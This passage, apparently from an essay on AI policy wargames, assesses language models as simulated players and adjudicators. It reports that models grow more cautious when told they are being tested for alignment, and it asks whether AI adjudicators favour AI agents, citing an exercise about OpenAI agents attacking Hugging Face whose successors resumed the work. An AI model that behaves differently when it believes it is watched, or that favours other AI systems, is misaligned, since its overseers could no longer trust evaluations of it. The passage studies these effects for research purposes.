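Hogan and Brennen also added the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to the adjudicator's instructions to get events that no player had ordered. In their sample game, several leaders of a breakaway province then changed sides. An adjudicator with this instruction will probably supply a surprise in every move, so the number of surprises is not evidence of how often real plans go wrong. The adjudicator's most common faults were repeating events from one move to the next and inventing plans that no player had proposed.

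Their example about AI uses HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which a group draws a card describing an AI incident and then responds to random injects. One simulated player stands in for the whole group. In the published run, a company's chess robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The model's first response lists six measures, including an apology, an investigation, a possible recall and safety training. In the inject that follows, employees are furious because they learned of the accident online. The first response included informing the family, the chess community and the public but not staff, so the random card exposed a real gap. The model's second response is another list, including open forums and more training.

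The program finishes this exercise in less than a minute, while people need twenty or more. But in the simulation the company can afford every measure at once, and no lawyer warns that an apology might count as admitting fault. A human group would have had to argue about cost and liability, and those arguments are much of the reason for holding the exercise.

### Models compared with people

*Human vs. Machine* reports a wargame played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon in a stand-off near the Taiwan Strait. In the second, they responded after the weapon had mistakenly killed or injured members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, 80 times for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on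 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

Those models are now outdated, but the experiment also exposed a problem with personas. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to, which the researchers called a "farcical harmony".

Hogan and Brennen got a different result with two invented countries that both want the same province. They ran each combination of personas 20 times. War broke out once when both leaders were doves, 4 times with one hawk and 14 times with two. However, the hawks were told to reach their goal "even if it requires starting a war", which comes close to telling the model to start one. By contrast, the sociopaths were only described as sociopaths, and the president had ordered their teams to avoid escalation.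 Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw probabilities. The difference between one war and four is also weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six.

Newer models are not clearly better at imitating people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the briefings and action menus that groups of students had used in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The menus had three to six options, so the second-round results were hardly better than random guessing, which would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

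Part of the drop may come from the set-up. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the published prompt has the model choose for every country in both rounds in a single answer. Also, only one group of students played each role, so nobody knows how often a second group would have made the same choices.

The other two tests put people and models in the same game. In April 2025 the CIA and In-Q-Tel ran a Snow Globe game in which six people worked on a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant. They could choose among six assistant personas, such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Tactician. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that three quarters of participants said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. With only six players, that must mean three of four respondents.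 Nobody played without an assistant for comparison. In earlier testing, a smaller model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else.

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the prompt, which assigned weights to Russian institutions and a penalty to escalation. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage. This split the participants between those who wanted to keep pressing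 and those who feared losing the public argument.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged the result. They found the moves coherent and recognisably Russian in their deniability, but too rational. The model never made a direct nuclear threat. It also offered Poland better terms on gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and suggests adding triggers such as humiliation to the prompt. That might make the model more volatile, but only where the prompt's writer expects Russia to be volatile. No human team played Russia for comparison, and Wolfe concedes that validating such behaviour is "inherently difficult".

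### What hundreds of runs can and cannot average out

Differences between simulated runs can come from the situation, the wording of the prompt, the choice of model or the randomness in each answer. Repeating the same set-up reduces only the effect of the randomness.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured the effect of wording on 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, between low and high, and each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

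Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for every model, by between 5 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 27 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). The sentence also changed which fact mattered most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without it, and civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it. These were single judgements, but a game consists of many such judgements, each depending on the ones before.

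Models also have lasting habits. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites an earlier study of nearly 32,000 choices in repeated games where players could cooperate or cheat. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them. Payne saw striking parallels in how newer models behaved in simulated nuclear crises. So replacing the model that plays Beijing could change the game's Chinese policy, and a thousand runs with the old model would not reveal this.

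Suppose an organiser wants to know how often China invades Taiwan in simulated play in general, not just in one set-up. As an illustration, let the share of runs with an invasion typically vary by 15 percentage points between models and by 10 between equally reasonable wordings. For a share near one half, *n* runs of one model with one wording give a typical error of

√(15² + 10² + 50²/*n*).

That is 21 points for 20 runs and still 18 points for 1,000. Spreading 200 runs evenly over five models and four wordings would reduce it to

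√(15²/5 + 10²/4 + 50²/200) ≈ 9 points.

Averaging the models' answers assumes that they err independently, and they probably don't, since developers train them on much the same text. In Solopova and colleagues' study, all six models mainly justified their actions by appealing to stability and cooperation, although they chose harsher actions in the second round. Adding a seventh similar model would not correct an error the six share. Even a perfect average would only describe how models play and would not be a forecast of China's actions.

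Another weakness of a single-model game is that both teams' plans and the adjudicator's ruling rest on the same assumptions. In a human game, the American and Chinese teams hold different beliefs about each other, and the adjudicator may hold a third view. If the model's assumptions include companies always obeying licensing laws, Northgate obeys, the government expects it to, and the adjudicator rules that the law works.

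### How steady a machine's rulings are

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested models as adjudicators in an exercise about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The test used 378 actions from nine games in which scripted players stated their odds. Under the rulebook, an action with a 60 per cent chance had to reach 9 on a 20-sided die, and good arguments added to the roll. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator. In one case the roll was 10, the arguments added 2, and the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, raised the target to 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

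Rerunning the same model, whether Claude Opus 5 or Gemini, changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when the model could only adjust the rulebook's numbers, and 14 to 16 per cent when it ruled freely. Each game had 42 actions, so about six outcomes would differ on a rerun under free adjudication, before any player reacted. Switching from one model to the other added only about 3 percentage points to the share of outcomes that changed, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

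The pass rate concealed most of the changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes but raised the number of successes only from 271 to 279, because it turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. What the exercise appeared to find could still change:

| Finding | Rulings behind it | Games, by rulebook | Games, by AI adjudicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
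| The lab gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators name a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

Epstein's advice to count the rulings behind a conclusion would suit human games too. Disagreement among human adjudicators can show which rulings are doubtful, but disagreement among the four models on the panel did not. The panel's outcomes departed from the rulebook's about as often when the models' answers were close together as when they were far apart. The models could also answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

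The experiment can't show which rulings were right, because no person ruled on the same actions. A model that stays close to the rulebook rules consistently partly because the rulebook is fixed. Epstein runs a wargaming consultancy, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

Persuasion may also cause errors, especially in matrix games, where arguments change the odds. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) describes a test for this in a role-playing game, where the model must decide whether an action needs a dice roll. The player describes the same action neutrally, with a claim of authority, with false logic or with something left out, so any change in the ruling comes from the rhetoric.

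### Changing one rule at a time

Simulated runs are more useful for comparing rules than for estimating how likely an outcome is. Intelligence Rising, for example, allows at most two policy actions per turn, which may explain why its governments react late. An organiser could have models play the game with a limit of two and then with a limit of four, changing nothing else. If the models make governments too slow by the same amount in both versions, subtracting one result from the other removes that error.

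The error may differ between the two, since Chupilkin's extra sentence changed both the average answer and how much each fact counted. The organiser should therefore repeat the comparison across models and wordings. Two limits, five models and four wordings, with ten runs of each combination, make 400 games. At an assumed five minutes per game, they would take about 33 hours of computing, compared with 1,600 hours for people playing four-hour games.

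In such a game, the rules are written in the prompt, so changing a rule also changes the prompt's wording. The organiser therefore needs a version that states the old limit in new words, and a second batch of runs of the original version to measure chance variation. If rewording the old limit shifts the results as much as raising it does, the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of the limit. Chupilkin's design can also test several rules together. If five rules can each be on or off, every run provides evidence about all five.

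If governments stop reacting late with all five models once the limit rises, the rule probably contributed to the late reactions in the human games, and a few human runs with the higher limit would be a good way to check. If governments react late under both limits, the rule is a less likely explanation, though the models might all tend to portray governments as slow.

### AI systems ruling on AI systems

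Epstein scripted the players partly so that no model would judge its own developer's play. Research that Epstein cites found that models prefer text they wrote themselves, and that this bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. Scripting removes this problem but leaves another conflict of interest, because the exercise concerned an OpenAI incident and the panel's four models came from OpenAI's competitors Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI.

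The finding about the next generation of agents raises a different question: whether AI adjudicators favor other AI systems when ruling on their success. In Epstein's tabulated results, every AI adjudicator let the agents resume their predecessors' work in at least as many games as the rulebook did, and the panel let them do so in all nine. This could reflect sympathy, a sound reading of the arguments or luck. Luck is a good candidate, because the finding rests on only 15 rulings and reruns of the same model moved it in both directions. As a first check, Epstein plans to have two human wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' answers.

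Chupilkin's result suggests a problem with using models as players. A game about AI safety mentions alignment and testing, and those words may make a model more cautious than it would be in a game about fishing rights. A simulated Northgate might then stop a dangerous project because the briefing resembles a test of the model itself. Organisers could check for this by using a briefing in half the runs that describes the same choices without AI safety terms.

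## Teaching games, research games and their effects on players

A minister who plays in a game may go back to work with a new opinion about China or AI, whereas a language model playing the Chinese government retains nothing from the run. Many organisers of AI games want players to change their minds, others want a record they can analyse, and some want both from the same game.

### How each kind of game fails

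A teaching game fails if players learn nothing or learn something false, while a research game fails if the organisers can't use its record to answer their question. Bartels's four types of policy game are all research games in this sense, because each collects evidence for later use.

A run of a game can succeed at teaching even if it fails as research. Suppose the facilitator of the Northgate game wants players to take computer security seriously, so she makes sure that the Chinese team's theft succeeds. Northgate's players learn that thieves want model weights, which is true. But because the facilitator chose the result before play, the record can't help anyone estimate how often such thefts succeed.

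In another session, the facilitator follows a table of odds exactly and logs every roll. The organisers get clean data on how the teams spent their budgets. The theft fails on an unlucky roll, nobody discusses the odds afterwards, and Northgate's players leave believing that a company can safely spend nothing on security.

### Design choices that help one purpose and hurt the other

A dramatic pace is useful for teaching. Intelligence Rising's deliberately fast timeline lets players face a transformative AI within four hours, but the dates in a game's record are not evidence of when such an AI will arrive.

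Coaching is harder to spot. Suppose a quarter of American teams would think of licensing large training runs without help. The facilitator hints at it to half of the other teams, and every team that gets the hint follows it. The record will then show licensing in

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5 per cent

of runs. A good teacher would give the hint, because players who never consider licensing can't learn what it does. A researcher would have to write down each hint and count those runs separately.

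A hint can also strengthen a finding if players ignore it. Intelligence Rising's facilitators offered a delay before deployment, which pushed players towards caution. No team took the delay in response to an imminent safety concern, and that is more telling than if nobody had mentioned a delay. By the same reasoning, a result that agrees with the lesson the organisers were teaching deserves less weight.

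A facilitator who is explaining rules and answering secret messages has little time to take notes, which may be why most Intelligence Rising games have no completed form. Separate notetakers solve that problem, though some officials will speak less freely in front of them. Online play would make recording easier, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players tend to lose interest or work on their emails.

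Teaching and research also conflict when a game is run repeatedly. If players misunderstand a rule, a teacher rewrites the briefing before the next session, which makes the two sessions hard to compare. A researcher would keep the confusing briefing until the series was complete, even though this would be worse for the players.

### What the AI games are for

Avin and colleagues write that planning a game starts with deciding whether it is for training, education, exploring futures or a mixture, and they chose a mixture. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later described Intelligence Rising as "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", though still useful for exploring plausible futures. They nonetheless drew advice for governments from it, including their recommendation on nationalisation.

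CSER lists three functions for the game. It should make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", pass on lessons from research on AI governance, and help the designers study how officials, company staff and students think about these matters. The third function, research, conflicts with the first. If a briefing changes what officials think, the designers can't learn their earlier views from the rest of the session and would have to ask about them before it starts.

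The briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell players that the game will show them dynamics "representative of the future of AI tech development". This gives players a reason to take the session seriously, but it also tells them, before play begins, that the future looks like a race between four powerful teams.

RAND also wants both findings and better-prepared officials from its exercises. It says it designed its European exercises to help senior officials engage practically with AI risks. Participants also concluded, for example, that giving the people most exposed to an attack specific, practical information is more useful than broad warnings or silence.

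The best argument for combining teaching and research in one game is that good players are scarce. A senior official will probably give up an afternoon more readily for training than for somebody else's research, and the organisers would waste a rare opportunity if they recorded nothing. The same discovery can also serve both purposes. When a group finds a gap in its own crisis plans, the players learn from it and a notetaker can record it as a finding.

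The argument against is that designers can end up reporting a lesson they chose in advance as a result. Intelligence Rising's designers want players to see that racing is dangerous, and under their rules companies usually race ahead. A reader can't tell how much of this is a finding and how much was built into the game. Organisers also have an interest in concluding that their workshop portrays AI accurately, especially if they hope governments will book it.

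Using one game for both teaching and research seems reasonable when the lesson and the research question are different. Intelligence Rising teaches players how dangerous AI races are, so its record is poor evidence on that question. It is decent evidence of how Western players picture the Chinese government, because the designers had no lesson to teach about that.

### What players enjoy, learn and do afterwards

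An organiser can ask whether players enjoyed a game, what they know afterwards, what they now believe about the future, and what they later do. Enjoyment is the easiest to measure but is weak evidence about the other three.

Avin and colleagues, who developed the game, report that their early players were highly satisfied. Most said they would like to play again, and many wanted to read more about the organisations and strategies in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, also developers of the game, believe it has effectively exposed participants to the complexities of governing AI.

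According to CSER, the team surveys participants before and after play, observes them during it and collects the facilitators' assessments, so better evidence should exist. CSER promised a series of publications "shortly", but in 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described an evaluation by Mani and co-authors as forthcoming. Its results do not seem to have appeared by October 2026, so outsiders can't yet check whether the game changes what players know or believe.

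The most detailed published answers come from a different game. *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, by Palha, Bouwer and colleagues, describes a four-hour game about AI and ethics at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. A megagame is a large role-play in which many teams share a room. In this one, the teams played nations and corporations, while journalists and an activist moved between them. Adjudicators judged the players' plans, then dice settled the outcome. Thirty people took part and 28 answered a questionnaire.

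Many players had a good time, and one wrote, "I had a blast!" But none said they had learned a lot about AI and ethics; 11 said they had learned something, ten a little and seven nothing. The questionnaire also asked about particular topics and let players answer that they already knew about them. The table converts some of the published percentages into numbers of people.

| After the game, I can describe or explain | Agree | Disagree | Already knew |
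|---|---|---|---|
| an ethical issue about the environment | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| an ethical issue about privacy or data governance | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| an ethical issue about transparency | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| an ethical issue about accountability | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| solutions that might reduce the ethical risks | 6 | 13 | 9 |

Of the 12 players who could not describe a privacy issue before the game, ten said they could afterwards. Of the 19 who could not explain solutions before the game, only six said they could afterwards. These players apparently learned about problems more easily than solutions. If AI policy games work the same way, an official could leave worried about an AI race without having learned how to stop it.

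The numbers are small, and the method is weak because the players rated themselves only once, after the game, and the respondents included some of the adjudicators. Someone who left with a wrong idea of transparency would also have ticked "agree".

*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a measure that can detect wrong ideas. Thirty adults, in groups of three, played a party game about AI image generators. The researchers graded each person's understanding before and after play as accurate (1), absent (0) or flawed (−1). A move from 0 to −1 means that the player learned something false. Researchers should report such moves separately, because other players' gains can offset them in an average. If six of ten players go from 0 to 1 and four go from 0 to −1, the average rises by 0.2 even though four players are worse informed.

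*VigiFlood* (2020), a game about flood warnings in which residents have to set the warning level themselves, offers another useful design. It asks players about their awareness of risk and what they intend to do in a flood, both before and after play, and separately asks what they think of the game. An AI game could do the same with questions that a lawyer could mark, such as who has the legal power to stop Northgate's next training run.

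Research on simulations in general is much more encouraging. A 2020 review by Olga Chernikova and colleagues combined 145 studies from higher education and found an average gain of 0.85 standard deviations in complex skills. A gain of that size puts the average student taught with a simulation ahead of about 80 per cent of the comparison group. But many of those simulations train skills that an expert can mark, such as diagnosing a patient. An AI game can teach negotiation or how a government committee works in this way, but nobody can yet judge whether a player's strategy for 2035 is a good one.

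People's beliefs are easy to change, so a change after a game is hard to interpret. In a pilot experiment described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson had about 100 people look at educational material on the catastrophic risks of AI for an average of three minutes. Afterwards 79 per cent reported being more concerned and 80 per cent more supportive of federal regulation. Some participants may have guessed which answer he hoped for. A similar rise after a four-hour game would be poor evidence that role-play had added anything, unless a comparison group had spent the same time reading.

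A game that trains officials matters most for its effect on their later decisions, which organisers seldom see. In one known case, Bell set up red teams after losing his fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002, but this was a single commander's response to a striking defeat.

### Whether vivid play makes a future seem likelier

Psychologists have found that imagining an event can make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory as more likely than the others did. Imagining can also affect behaviour. In a 1982 study, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter asked some householders to picture themselves using cable television and gave others ordinary information about it. The first group later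 subscribed to cable at more than twice the rate of the second.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an illness. When the symptoms were easy to picture, the students thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were vague, trying to imagine them made the illness seem less likely. A slow fall in chip prices is harder to picture than the theft of Northgate's model, so a game might make players underestimate the chance of quiet futures as well as overestimate the chance of dramatic ones.

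These experiments had participants imagine events for a few minutes, and none involved AI. A game lasts much longer, and players have to act on what they imagine, so its effect could be stronger. It could also be weaker, because players see the dice and hear one another's doubts.

CSER's aim of making radically transformative AI feel more plausible is legitimate if players leave thinking only that it could happen. The danger is that they leave thinking it probably will, or that it will happen the way they played it. Film could spread the same impression to people who have never played and who, unlike players, can't dispute a ruling. *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*, a fundraising page for a documentary that shares Intelligence Rising's name, describes senior technologists, military strategists and policymakers wargaming an AI escalation, and calls the film "a rehearsal".

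The designers can reasonably reply that people may start with estimates that are too low. Avin and colleagues cite the futures researcher Harvey DeWeerd, who found that readers reject predictions that differ from their own, yet accept equally strange events once they have happened. Many specialists did underestimate recent AI progress, so a game that raised a player's estimate in 2020 may have corrected it. But the psychological effect works for accurate and inaccurate futures alike, so a rise in players' estimates is no evidence that the new estimates are better.

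### Whether a game teaches officials to expect a race

Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to show the game to people in Washington, especially in the Trump administration, to help them realise that AI development needs some coordination. The Axios article opens by saying that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. An official could conclude from the same session either that a race is dangerous or that the other side will race.

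These messages push in opposite directions, as a small invented model shows. Two governments each choose to go slowly or to race. If both go slowly, each gets 4 points. A government that races while the other goes slowly gets 3, and the slow one gets nothing. If both race, each gets 2. Let *p* be an official's estimate of the chance that the other government will go slowly. Going slowly is better if

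4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 2/3. An official who arrives with *p* at 70 per cent prefers to go slowly. If four hours of watching teams race lowers *p* to 60 per cent, the same official now prefers to race. An official in the other capital might reason the same way after a similar game.

Suppose the official also learns that a race is worse than it seemed, worth only half a point to each side. Going slowly is then better whenever *p* is above 1/3, so the official would still choose it when *p* is 60 per cent. The net effect depends on which lesson is stronger. A survey that asked only about concern would not show this effect, because both lessons make people more concerned. An organiser who trains officials should ask separately how bad they think a race would be and how likely they think the other side is to hold back.

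A player's role may also affect what they take away from a game. Avin and colleagues cite a 1995 bargaining experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, in which people interpreted the same material differently depending on the side they were given. Someone who plays America's defence secretary for an afternoon may remember Chinese thefts better than American ones. Swapping roles for the last turn would be an easy precaution.

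### Whether a debrief puts it right

In Intelligence Rising's debrief, players judge how well they met their role's goals and say what surprised them. Avin and colleagues expect the discussion both to challenge the facilitator's biases and to strengthen players' "internalization of what they have learned". These aims can conflict, because a discussion that helps players remember what the game taught them also reinforces any false lessons.

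Telling people that something was artificial doesn't always undo its effect. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, then told them at random that they had done well or badly. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were invented, people who had received good scores still rated their own ability higher than people who had received bad ones. The false beliefs mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained in the debrief how such impressions survive.

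This suggests that the warning in Intelligence Rising's debriefs about the fast timeline may not be enough. The facilitator could also explain that acting out a future tends to make it seem more likely, and that players feel they have seen 2030 partly because they spent an afternoon acting it out.

A 2013 review by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, covering 46 groups of participants, found that debriefs improve performance by about 25 per cent on average. The people in those studies were mostly learning to perform a task, so the review is good evidence that debriefs improve task performance, but it doesn't show that they correct exaggerated beliefs about the future.

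The evidence for showing people contrasting outcomes is more direct. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people became less biased towards the ending they had explained first after they explained another plausible ending, even if it was not the opposite one. A second four-hour game takes a lot of time, but organisers with 24 players could run three tables at once from the same opening and hold a joint debrief. If one table ended in a treaty, one in a war and one with a stalled project, every player would learn about all three outcomes. If all three ended in a race, the organisers should say which rules helped to cause it.

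With a single table, players could spend 20 minutes changing one ruling and describing how the run would then have ended. An experiment could check whether this helps. Half the sessions would end with the usual debrief and half with the alternative endings, and players would estimate the chance of a race before play, after play, after the debrief and three months later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of δ points between the two kinds of session, when players' changes of mind vary with a standard deviation of σ points, an organiser needs roughly

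16σ²/δ²

players in each half. If σ is 20 and δ is 10, that is 64 players, or eight games of eight people. The organiser would need somewhat more than 16 games in total, because people who play together influence one another. The second estimate would show what play did on its own, and the last would show how much of it was left when the players had been back at work for a while.
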